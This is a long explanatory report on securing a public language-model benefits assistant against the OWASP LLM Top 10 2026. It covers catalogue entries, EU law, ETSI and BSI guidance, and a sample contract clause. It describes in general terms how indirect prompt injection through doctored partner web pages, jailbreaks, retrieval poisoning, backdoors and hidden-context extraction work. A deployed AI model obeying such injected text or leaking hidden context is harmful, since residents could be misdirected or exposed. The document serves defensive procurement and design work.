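# Protecting public language-model services against a standard catalogue of attacks: what can be required, how it is checked, and what risk remains

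## What a public language-model service exposes, and what the standard catalogue lists

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and public authorities build applications on such models, such as customer-service chats, search assistants and tools that explain forms. A public language-model service is an application of this kind that anyone can use, either anonymously or with an easily obtained account. The operator is the organisation that runs the service. Few operators train their own model. Most rent one from another company, the model provider, and pay according to how much text goes in and comes out.

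People attack public language-model services out of curiosity or for gain, so contracts, policies and standards sometimes require "maximal" protection against named attacks, usually prompt injection, data extraction and abuse. They often refer to a published catalogue for the details. The meaning of such a requirement depends first on which parts make up the service and what the catalogue contains.

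### One message through a benefits assistant

In a hypothetical example, a city adds a benefits assistant to its website. Anyone can open the chat without logging in and ask about housing allowance, child benefit or deadlines. The assistant draws on the web pages of the city and of partner organisations, such as a tenants' advice centre. Residents who log in can also ask about the status of their own application. The assistant receives 100,000 messages a month.

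A resident logs in to a city's language-model service and asks whether the office has decided on her housing allowance and whether it still needs her rental contract. Her browser sends the question to the city's server, along with session data that identify her. Filters check the message first. Some are ordinary software, such as limits on message length or messages per minute. Others are small models that estimate whether a message is an attack or a request for something harmful.

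The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this request. It starts with the system prompt, instructions that the developers wrote in advance (answer questions about benefits only, use plain language, promise nothing). It then adds descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the new question, and passages from web pages, which it finds by retrieval. Software has already cut the pages into passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the resident's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The system prompt, the tool descriptions and any internal policy rules are hidden context, meaning the city does not intend users to see them.

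All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a practitioner's guide to the catalogue discussed below, Eric (2026) points out that the system prompt, the user's words and a retrieved page do not differ in type within that sequence, which causes much of the trouble with prompt injection.

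The web pages explain which documents an application needs, but they contain nothing about this resident's case. To look that up, the model needs a tool, which is a function in ordinary software that it can request. The model writes a structured request for the case-status lookup. The city's server runs the lookup, ideally for the person identified by the login session and never for a case number supplied by the model. The result, "rental contract missing", is added to the context, and the model runs again to write an answer. Output filters check the text, the chat page turns it into formatted web content with clickable links, and the resident reads that she should upload the contract.

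Attackers can target nearly every stage of this process. Prompt injection is input that makes the model behave in ways its developers did not intend. It is direct when a user types it, such as a message that gets the assistant to answer questions about topics other than benefits. It is indirect when it arrives in other content the model reads, such as a doctored passage on the advice centre's page that leads the assistant to send residents to a fraudulent website. A jailbreak is a direct attack that makes the model produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as help forging a payslip.

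### What public access changes

A tool for the city's own caseworkers could have the same architecture and the same weak points, but its users would be known employees, and anyone who spent an afternoon trying to break it would risk having to answer to a manager. The public assistant's users are strangers, and the city can block only a browser session or a network address, either of which a person can replace within minutes. The login protects the case lookup against outsiders, but an attacker may be a resident with a genuine account.

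An attacker can also keep trying for free, because the city pays for the tokens. Someone who sends 200 different wordings in one evening accounts for 0.2% of the month's traffic. Attackers can learn a little from each refusal about what to change, and wordings that worked on other services circulate publicly. A control that stops a single careless attempt may therefore be much less effective against someone patient enough to try many wordings.

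The model's context also includes text that neither the city nor the user wrote. When the service retrieves partner pages, anyone who can edit those pages can put text into the context. That includes anyone who has broken into the partner's website or can post in a comment field that the indexing software copies. An internal tool that reads outside pages has the same problem, but in the public service a doctored passage can reach any of thousands of residents who have done nothing unusual.

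### The ten entries of the OWASP list

An attack catalogue is a published, versioned list of types of attack or weakness. The most natural one for language-model service requirements to cite comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known for its Top 10 list of web-application risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the current list for language models, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, in early August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, each entry describes a risk and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. The table lists the entries in OWASP's order and shows where each one affects the city's assistant.

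| Entry | Meaning in one line | Part of the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | The chat box; retrieved partner pages |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Personal, confidential or proprietary data reach someone with no right to them | Case records; stored conversations |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | The case lookup, if it can open any file or change one |
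| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset, add-on or software package from outside carries a flaw or a manipulation | The rented model; the chat and retrieval software |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts data used for training, fine-tuning or embeddings | The index of web pages; any training on past chats |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Use without limits causes outages, ruinous bills or copying of the model | Every message, since the city pays by the token |
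| LLM07 Misinformation | Believable but wrong output leads people or software to act on it | The displayed answer on eligibility or deadlines |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Users obtain or reconstruct text meant only for the model | System prompt, tool descriptions, policy rules |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the retrieval index let people fetch, infer or plant content | The passage index and its access rules |
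| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | The chat page that displays links and formatting |

### How OWASP ranked them

Earlier editions relied only on a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks matter most. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that the project built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. The vote received 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The project leaders chose this balance because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incident data could still move an entry by a tier where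 it differed sharply from the vote.

The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account by a vendor of security-testing tools, says even that rise was probably too small.

By contrast, practitioners voted prompt injection first, although it would not have made the list of ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this reading, the low count reflects how hard organisations work to prevent prompt injection, and the danger is greater than the count suggests.

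That may well be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it. An incident database contains successful attacks that somebody noticed, wrote up and submitted. It does not include the number of attempts or separate well-defended services from neglected ones. The count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried, if operators missed successful injections or kept quiet about them, or if a leak that began with an injection was recorded as a disclosure. Vulnerability databases also tend to list flaws in products that many organisations install, so a successful injection against one city's own configuration of a rented model would rarely be listed. To test the explanation, someone would have to compare similar services with strong and weak defences and see whether the weak ones suffer more successful injections.

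There is also some tension within OWASP's own account. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the model's own resistance can hardly explain the low count for injection, and the filters and restricted permissions around the model would have to explain it instead. OWASP also takes the high count for misinformation largely at face value while explaining away the low count for injection. Both readings could be correct, but prompt injection's first place rests on informed opinion, so a requirement that cites the ranking as proof of frequency overstates the evidence.

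The catalogue's order matters less to a particular operator than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the assistant's 100,000 monthly answers misstate a deadline or an eligibility rule. Some of those 1,000 wrong answers will cost people money, and the city might reasonably worry about them before it worries about a visitor who gets the assistant to write a rude poem.

### Attacks, weaknesses and a harm without an attacker

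DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's diagram, which arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring contains the routes of attack, which are prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains conditions that make a successful attack worse, namely hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency. The centre contains the resulting harms, which are disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

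In the city's case, a doctored partner page would be the way in. If the lookup tool has permission to open any resident's file, that excess permission allows a misled chatbot to cause a data breach. The harm is that a resident sees a neighbour's income statement. The same page would do far less if the tool could open only the logged-in resident's file. The rings overlap somewhat. Eric notes that OWASP draws the middle-ring entries with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring (a compromised tool can itself start an attack), and that some supply-chain attacks cause harm directly.

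The differences matter once somebody writes "protect the service against the OWASP Top 10" into a contract. Prompt injection is something a person does, so a tester can try it and count how often it works. Excessive agency is a property of the design. The city removes it by taking away a permission, and an inspector can verify this by reading the configuration, even if nobody attacks. Improper output handling is a fairly conventional programming flaw, in which the chat page uses text without checking it first.

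Misinformation does not require an attacker. For example, the assistant might tell a resident that she has until 31 March when the deadline was 28 February, and she would lose a month's allowance. Access controls do not help, because the error involves no permission or tool call. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends that operators ground answers in authoritative, current sources and have claims verified before anyone acts on them. The city would check this by measuring how often answers are wrong, because a count of blocked attacks would not include these errors. Unbounded consumption can also happen by accident. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes. A system stuck in a loop drains a budget as thoroughly as an attacker does.

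### What "prompt injection, data extraction and abuse" leaves out

The three terms common in requirements match the catalogue only loosely. Prompt injection has its own entry, LLM01, which in 2026 also covers instructions hidden in images or audio. That part doesn't apply to a text-only chat until the city lets residents upload photographs of letters.

Data extraction means using the service to obtain data or model properties to which the user has no right. OWASP has no entry under that name and divides the subject among several others. LLM02 covers personal and confidential data, LLM08 covers hidden context, and part of LLM09 covers people who retrieve passages they have no right to see or infer what other customers' documents contain. Copying a model by querying it many times is also extraction, but OWASP lists it under LLM06, Unbounded Consumption, where a reader looking for data protection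 would not expect it.

Abuse fits the catalogue least well. LLM06 covers abuse that exhausts the service's capacity or budget, and the catalogue covers harmful content mainly as a possible result of prompt injection. None of the ten entries is about using the service for something the city never offered, such as a student getting the benefits assistant to write his history essay simply by asking.

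The three terms do not cover five entries: excessive agency, supply chain, poisoning, misinformation and improper output handling. Excessive agency is the most serious omission because practitioners say this is where damage occurs, and incident data support them. It rose from sixth place to third for that reason. A supplier could claim to have addressed all three terms and still deliver a lookup tool with write access to every case file.

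Supply-chain and poisoning attacks are easy to forget because they do their damage before any suspicious message arrives. An SC Media article produced with OWASP lists parts of a language model's supply chain that go beyond ordinary software packages. They include third-party models, training data, adapters (small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves) and other model files, any of which an attacker could manipulate or replace. The city's chain would include the provider's model, the library that cuts web pages into passages, and perhaps an adapter that a contractor downloaded to improve the assistant's handling of official German or Spanish. The usual protection is a record of each component's provenance, which shows where it came from, who handled it and whether anyone altered it on the way. The city can insist on fixed versions of the library and the adapter and compare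 their checksums. But it cannot inspect the provider's training data, so for the model, the most important component, it depends on what the provider discloses and promises.

Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or the service relies on. Eric lists initial training, later fine-tuning, the creation of embeddings, the intake of documents for retrieval, and continuous learning from use as points where it can happen. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. A simpler case is more realistic for the city. Somebody changes the advice centre's page to state a wrong income limit, the indexing software copies the page overnight, and from the next morning the assistant repeats the figure to everyone who asks. If the altered page contains an instruction to the model, the result is an indirect injection. Invicti stresses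 that an injection stored in a retrieval collection persists and affects every later conversation that draws on it.

Checking messages one at a time does little against either risk, because the contamination sits in components that all requests share. The city could keep a list of approved sources, have a person review changes to partner pages that contain amounts or deadlines, and save old versions of the index so that it can restore them. It should also think hard before fine-tuning on past chats, because on an anonymous service that would let any visitor contribute training data.

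### Other catalogues, and the edition

Requirements often cite two other publications alongside the OWASP list. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of what attackers do to AI systems, step by step from reconnaissance to final effect. It gives each technique a code and includes case studies, and security teams use it to plan test attacks and describe incidents. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in general, with a glossary. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and it summarises the research on each. The doctored partner page described earlier falls under one broad entry in OWASP's list, with advice for developers. An analyst using ATLAS would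 record it as a chain of techniques, and one using NIST AI 100-2 would classify it as indirect prompt injection and ask whether the attacker wanted to disrupt the service, falsify its answers or obtain private data. None of the three is a checklist with pass marks, though OWASP's separate verification standard, AISVS, comes closer to one.

In a press release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mentions mappings from its list to "NIST, MITRE ATLAS, CWE", the last being a catalogue of software weaknesses. Going by the nine frameworks that Invicti lists, the NIST documents are the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. NIST AI 100-2 is not among the nine, so a buyer who cites it alongside the OWASP list will have to work out how the two correspond.

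OWASP also limits the LLM list to models that serve as components inside an application. For models that take actions, with tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences, it refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The benefits assistant is a borderline case. It is arguably still a component, because it has a single lookup that can only read the user's own file. If the city later lets it submit applications or change bank details, a requirement that names only the LLM list will be out of date.

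The lists also change, so a requirement has to name the edition. Eight of the ten codes changed meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions; only LLM01 and LLM02 kept theirs. Without a year, "LLM07" in a contract could mean System Prompt Leakage (2025) or Misinformation (2026), which have hardly any controls in common. LLM05 changed from Improper Output Handling to Data and Model Poisoning.

Some entries have also changed name or scope. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure and now covers tool descriptions, developer instructions and retrieved policy text, so a supplier who had tested only for system prompt leaks would have covered only a fraction of the new entry. OWASP reworked Unbounded Consumption around the imbalance between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the operator. Invicti reports that the entry now calls for spending caps and token-aware limits,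 because limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. If the city's assistant has no limit other than twenty messages a minute, it may look adequate under the older edition but deficient under the newer one. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, but its scope grew to include chat pages that automatically load external images or links named in the model's output, which can leak data unnoticed.

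A contract that cites "the current version" of the OWASP list can be ambiguous. When Eric checked OWASP's website on 5 August 2026, and again on 12 August, the main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and stated that no newer one existed, but the 2026 document was already available on the project's resource page. The resource page was dated 3 August and the document's cover 4 August. By the second check, OWASP had changed the publication date in the document to "to be determined". A buyer and a supplier who each looked up the current list that week could have found different editions, both on the official site. A contract can avoid this problem by giving the list's full title with its year, writing the codes in their long form (LLM08:2026, for example), and attaching a copy of the document.

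## What a requirement of maximal protection can mean

Suppose the city's contract for the benefits assistant contains the clause "the service shall be maximally protected against the attacks in the catalogue". Six months after launch, somebody alters the tenants' advice centre's page, and for an afternoon the assistant sends residents to a fraudulent website. The city tells the supplier, the company that built the assistant, that it has broken the contract. The supplier answers that it had installed every filter it could buy. Both have a case, because "maximally protected" can stand for at least five different promises:

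- **Zero success:** no attack in the catalogue ever succeeds.
- **Best available:** the service uses the best controls that exist.
- **Proportionate reduction:** the supplier reduces risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it gains.
- **Named controls:** every control in an agreed list is in place.
- **Measured limit:** the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reach a defined goal in an agreed test, stays below a stated figure.

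### No attack ever succeeds

The city probably meant that no attack should succeed. Suppose the assistant resists all but one in 100,000 attempts, and people make 1,000 attempts a month. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here, that is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence understates the risk.

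The city could try to reach zero risk by removing parts of the assistant. Removing the case lookup would stop anyone from using the assistant to read a case file, and removing partner pages would close the easiest route for indirect injection by outsiders. Visitors could still get the model to write something false or offensive, so the city would have it choose from forty prewritten answers instead. An oddly worded question could still bring up the wrong deadline, so the city would replace the model's choice with a menu, which would leave it with the kind of FAQ page it had before it bought the assistant.

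Residents use an assistant because they can describe their situation in their own words and get an answer that fits it. This works only if text from strangers can influence the output, and attackers exploit that influence. So regardless of any mathematical proof of impossibility, a supplier can keep a promise that no attack will succeed only if the service gives no useful answers. An outsider could disprove the promise with one successful attack but could never confirm it, because the next attack might succeed however many had failed.

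It is still reasonable to require that some outcomes never happen. The city can insist that no resident ever sees a neighbour's file through the lookup, because the server can enforce this using the login session, whatever the model writes. Programmers make mistakes, so this isn't a guarantee, but an inspector can read the code, and if a file does leak, the supplier can find and repair the defect.

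### The best controls, or enough of them

A supplier can more plausibly promise the best available controls, but "best" is ambiguous. The filter that blocks the most attacks is usually not the one that lets the most genuine questions through. People asking about benefits also write things that look suspicious out of context, such as "what happens if I don't tell you my boyfriend moved in?"

Each added filter blocks more genuine messages. If one filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, that is about 1,000 a month. Three such filters with independent errors block nearly 3,000. A supplier who has promised maximal protection has no reason to stop at three, and the clause sets no limit on cost.

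"Available" is also unclear. It could mean products that other operators already run, or a method that researchers published last week. German law has separate terms for the two. *Stand der Technik* refers to advanced methods proven in practice, while *Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik* refers to the latest scientific knowledge and is much more demanding. To check the promise, an outsider would have to survey the market on the relevant date and then defend a ranking that another expert could dispute.

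Proportionate reduction limits how much protection the supplier must add. British safety law has long used a similar test, under which an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the city expects doctored pages to cause €30,000 of harm a year, and an additional filter would halve that for €40,000. The filter would also wrongly refuse 500 residents a month, whose calls to the office would cost €8 each, or €48,000 a year. The city would pay €88,000 to avoid €15,000 of harm, nearly six times the gain, so it could fairly decline the filter.

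If the expected harm were €300,000, the same filter would be well worth buying, but nobody has a reliable figure for the expected harm. An outsider can check whether the city did the calculation and whether its assumptions are sensible, though reasonable people could still disagree about the result. This reading does count wrongly refusing residents as a drawback, which the promises of zero success and best available controls leave out.

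### Lists and limits

A requirement to install a list of named controls, such as a message filter, a read-only lookup and a spending cap, is the easiest kind to meet and to check. But an inspector who only confirms that each control is present will pass a filter whose threshold is so high that it never blocks anything. Lists also become outdated, and a supplier who is paid to complete one has little reason to address attacks that its authors didn't foresee.

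The OWASP list cannot serve this purpose as it stands, because the parties would still have to decide which of its suggested mitigations the supplier must install and in what form. AISVS is better suited to it.

With a measured limit, the parties look at results, but the limit is meaningless until they say what counts as one attempt. If the limit is 1% per attempt, someone who tries 200 wordings in an evening, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. To hold that person's chance to 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 3,900. A limit should therefore apply to an attacker with a stated number of tries.

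A contract that limits the attack success rate also needs to limit the share of genuine questions the assistant may refuse. An assistant that refuses every message has an attack success rate of zero, and a supplier under pressure to pass the test will move in that direction. With both limits, the supplier has to reduce successful attacks without making the assistant refuse too many genuine questions. An outsider can check both figures by repeating the test, but the results hold only for the attacks in the test and the version of the service tested.

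### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses this subject, but only for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. One of those uses is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. An assistant that explains the rules and reads out a case status is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the city let it assess who qualifies.

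The first sentence of paragraph 5 seems to require that almost no attacks succeed: high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The next sentence, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in this wording, which seems right. The paragraph also calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The last three would be unnecessary if legislators had expected prevention to work every time.

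The closest wording to "maximally" in Article 15 of the Act is in paragraph 4, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible". That phrase concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, so a buyer who quotes it in a clause about attacks is citing the wrong paragraph. Article 15 also requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but it does not require them to declare an attack success rate.

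*Article 15*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, breaks the same article down into a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether someone has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The list makes an auditor's work easier, but a system can pass that check even if its test results are very poor.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the requirements' application dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that launches an eligibility checker next spring therefore gets extra time, but must comply by August 2030 even if the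 design stays the same.

The Omnibus is also unusually explicit about when safeguards on generative AI are good enough. It bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including general systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12, preventive measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. Sufficient reduction is therefore acceptable even for material this harmful. This test combines the best-available reading with a requirement for evidence of results. It applies only to this ban and has little to do with a text-only benefits chat, but a drafter could borrow its structure.

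The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the assistant, because the lookup processes personal data and residents type their names and problems into the chat. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The city must therefore reduce risk proportionately, considering the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article also mentions a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

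The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a breach doesn't by itself prove a violation of Article 32. Hackers had taken personal data from the Bulgarian tax agency, and the court held that the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The city would bear the same burden after an incident, so records of what it considered and tested are worth keeping.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products, has the strictest-sounding rule. Based on a risk assessment and where the requirement is applicable, manufacturers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Because the rule covers only known vulnerabilities, it falls well short of requiring that no attack succeed. In effect, manufacturers must fix a list of discovered flaws before selling, so the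 rule resembles the named-controls reading, except that the list contains flaws to fix rather than controls to apply.

The wording doesn't make clear whether prompt injection belongs on such a list. Language models are well known to be susceptible to it, and if that general weakness counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, it is hard to see how anyone could sell a product that contains a language model. Regulators will more likely look at flaws in specific products, such as a chat window that automatically loads images from any address the model writes.

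The rule mostly doesn't apply to hosted services. The Act covers products with digital elements. It also covers a product's remote data processing if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A chat on the city's own website is not a product in this sense. If a company sells a benefits app that relies on the company's own hosted assistant, the Act covers both the app and the assistant. It also covers software that a supplier sells to the city to install on the city's own servers.

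### The ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI counted 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" in the specification at launch, covering five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal. A revised version became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

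A buyer who quoted the document selectively could find support for almost any of the five promises. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", with no qualification. A few paragraphs later, operators are to consider, among other things, "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls. The same group of provisions ends with a warning that AI systems remain riskier than one might like even with these controls. The duty to withstand attacks makes sense only as a design goal within those limits, so the document as a whole fits the promise of proportionate reduction.

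The numbered provisions can also be used as a checklist, and ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance. A checklist needs to distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. The standard requires operators to test before deployment but only recommends that they use independent testers. It also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A supplier could conform to the standard and do neither, unless the contract makes these recommendations binding.

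The two editions also differ in their normative references, the outside documents needed to apply them. The April specification, TS 104 223, lists 21, including OWASP's AI Exchange and the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS. The December standard, EN 304 223, lists none and moves these documents to its informative references, which conformance does not require. A contract that names TS 104 223 might therefore bring in documents that one naming EN 304 223 leaves out.

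### The German guide on evasion attacks

The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, gives more technical detail in *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, a guide published in November 2025 to attacks that manipulate a model while it is running. Evasion attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, but not poisoning of training data, so a contract that relied on this guide alone would leave part of the OWASP list uncovered. The BSI's announcement, quoted by Paganini (2025) in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, is addressed to developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained model, a group that includes the city and its supplier.

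Hussain, in *BSI*, a summary on the website of the cloud company ayedo, describes four levels of countermeasures:

1. **The system and the model.** Filters check input and output, structured prompts separate instructions from user data, and further training makes the model more resistant.
2. **Data and execution.** The operator isolates processes from one another and gives the model only the permissions it needs.
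3. **Interaction with the outside.** The architecture limits what a misled model can do. One design uses two models, so that the one that reads untrusted text has no privileges.
4. **Organisation and management.** Staff label what the model generates, keep the basis of its decisions traceable and have a procedure for incidents.

According to Hussain, the BSI suggests a baseline of three measures: minimising the actions the model can trigger, labelling data and the reasons for actions, and structured prompts. These differ considerably in strength. In the benefits assistant, minimising actions means that the lookup can only read the logged-in resident's file, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. Structured prompts mark a partner page as material to consult, but this only works if the model respects the marking, which an attacker will try to prevent. If the city could implement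 only one of the three measures, it should minimise the actions the model can trigger.

The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the guide: "currently there is no single bullet proof solution for mitigating evasion attacks". Read narrowly, this leaves open whether a combination of measures might be bulletproof. But in the announcement that Paganini quotes, the agency says only that the countermeasures "can make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage", so it probably does not expect even the full set to stop every attack.

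*Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag, adds that the BSI checked that the countermeasures already exist in tools or software libraries. This gives some content to "best available", because a supplier can't dismiss the measures as research ideas. According to the notice, the guide isn't presented as exhaustive, its practical value depends on the individual case, and those responsible should keep up with the state of the art and use it as a basis for assessing risk. The guide therefore supports requiring the named controls in its checklist as a minimum, and proportionate risk reduction beyond them.

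### Who has to do what

"The service shall be protected" leaves open who must protect it, and at least three organisations are involved. Under ETSI EN 304 223, the model provider is a Developer and the city is a System Operator. The city is also a Data Custodian because it controls access to the case records. The supplier is a Developer because that term includes anyone who adapts a model or system, and it may also be a System Operator if it deploys the assistant for the city. The table applies the standard's duties to the assistant.

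| Matter | Model provider | Supplier and city |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own resistance | Tests the model and reports threats it cannot resolve | Rerun evaluations on the model they intend to use |
| Access to data and tools | Limits how fast customers can query the model | Decide what the lookup can open and which pages the index includes |
| Testing the service | Supports the operator's tests and should share its own findings | Test the finished assistant before launch |
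| Changes to the model | Announces security updates; should offer previews and fixed versions | Assess the change; the city tells residents before a model update |
| Operation and incidents | Supplies security updates where possible | Keep logs, an incident plan and a recovery plan |
| Known weaknesses | Passes them on to the operator | The city tells residents in terms they can use |

Under the last row, if the provider reports that text on web pages can mislead its model, the city has to tell residents, even though it may not like doing so. It could do this with a line under the chat window asking them to check any deadline against their official letter.

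The division follows what each party can control. Only the provider can retrain the model. But the provider has never seen the city's case database and cannot know that the lookup accepts any file number, so the city still has its own duties even if the model is excellent. The AI Act makes a similar separation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a conference paper, analyses Article 15 on high-risk systems alongside Article 55 on general-purpose models. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its infrastructure adequately. That helps against theft of the model but does not affect how the city configures its lookup.

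The weak point in this arrangement is the city's lack of bargaining power with the model provider. The city's contract binds its supplier, but a large model provider usually offers everyone the same terms and will not sign a city's security annex. The city can require the supplier to choose a provider that offers fixed model versions and announces their withdrawal. It can also agree with the supplier in advance what happens if the model changes anyway. The supplier can't prevent the change, but it can retest and switch off whatever no longer passes.

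### The clause, rewritten

A usable clause combines several of the five promises and assigns each to the risks it suits. The numbers in the version below are illustrative, and a city should set its own after a trial run.

> **1. Catalogue.** "Catalogue" means the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, entries LLM01:2026 to LLM10:2026, in the copy attached as Annex A. A later edition applies only once both parties agree in writing. **2. Assets.** The supplier shall protect residents' case records and stored conversations; the correctness of answers about eligibility, amounts and deadlines; the links the assistant displays; and the monthly model budget. **3. Attacker.** The supplier shall protect these assets against a person who has a browser, a genuine resident account and knowledge of published attack techniques, can edit one partner page, and can make up to 200 attempts at each goal. Annex D covers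 attacks on the model provider and on the city's login system. **4. Controls.** The supplier shall operate the controls in Annex B. At a minimum, the server takes the resident's identity from the login session; the case lookup can only read; the index contains only approved sources; the chat page displays only links to approved sites; a daily cap limits spending; and the supplier uses fixed, verified versions of all components whose version it can fix. **5. Test.** Before launch, a tester independent of the supplier shall inspect these controls and attack the complete service, adapting the attempts to the controls. Annex C defines the goals, the scoring and the set of ordinary questions. **6. Limits.** (a) The tester obtains no other resident's data and changes no record. (b) For every other goal in Annex C, the tester succeeds in at most 2 of 40 series of up to 200 attempts. (c) Of 1,000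 ordinary questions, the assistant wrongly refuses at most 10 and misstates an amount, deadline or eligibility rule in at most 5. **7. Retest.** The supplier shall have the relevant tests repeated before any change to the model version, the system prompt, the tools or the kinds of source in the index, after any successful attack, and at least every twelve months. If the provider changes the model without notice, the supplier shall switch off the case lookup until the assistant has passed again. **8. Remaining risk.** The supplier shall report every successful attack and every unresolved weakness to the director of the benefits office. The director shall accept the remaining risk in writing for at most twelve months, order further measures, or take the function out of service.

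Item 6 deliberately treats the risks differently. The zero in (a) is realistic only because item 4 puts the case records behind ordinary software, and a single successful attack there would indicate a defect. The figure in (b) allows some attacks to succeed because preventing them depends partly on the model's judgement. The limits in (c) stop the supplier from passing (b) by refusing everybody, and they also cover misinformation.

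Item 3 deliberately limits the attacker. Someone with 5,000 attempts and a month may well get further, and the supplier would not be in breach. If the city finds that unacceptable, it can raise the number of attempts and pay for the longer test. At 200 attempts per series, testing one goal already takes up to 8,000 messages, which is affordable with automation but expensive if a skilled person has to adapt each series by hand.

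Item 2 leaves out hidden context. The supplier must still address LLM08:2026, and the sensible way is to keep passwords and personal data out of the system prompt. A visitor who extracts the prompt then learns only that the assistant has instructions to be polite and stick to the subject of benefits.

The parties should also check the edition in item 1 before signing, especially outside the English-speaking world. A slide deck by Kirsch (2025) for the German security consultancy HiSolutions links to a German version of the OWASP list, but it is the 2025 edition, so a city lawyer should not attach it to the clause above.

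## Prompt injection: how it works and what limits the damage

The rewritten clause allows no leak of another resident's data, but it accepts a few successful attacks on anything that depends on the model's judgement. It treats the two differently because of how a language model reads its input.

### One sequence without a boundary

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and assigns a probability, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), to every token that could come next. The application picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The sequence is the model's only input, so there is no separate place for text that the model should read but not follow as instructions.

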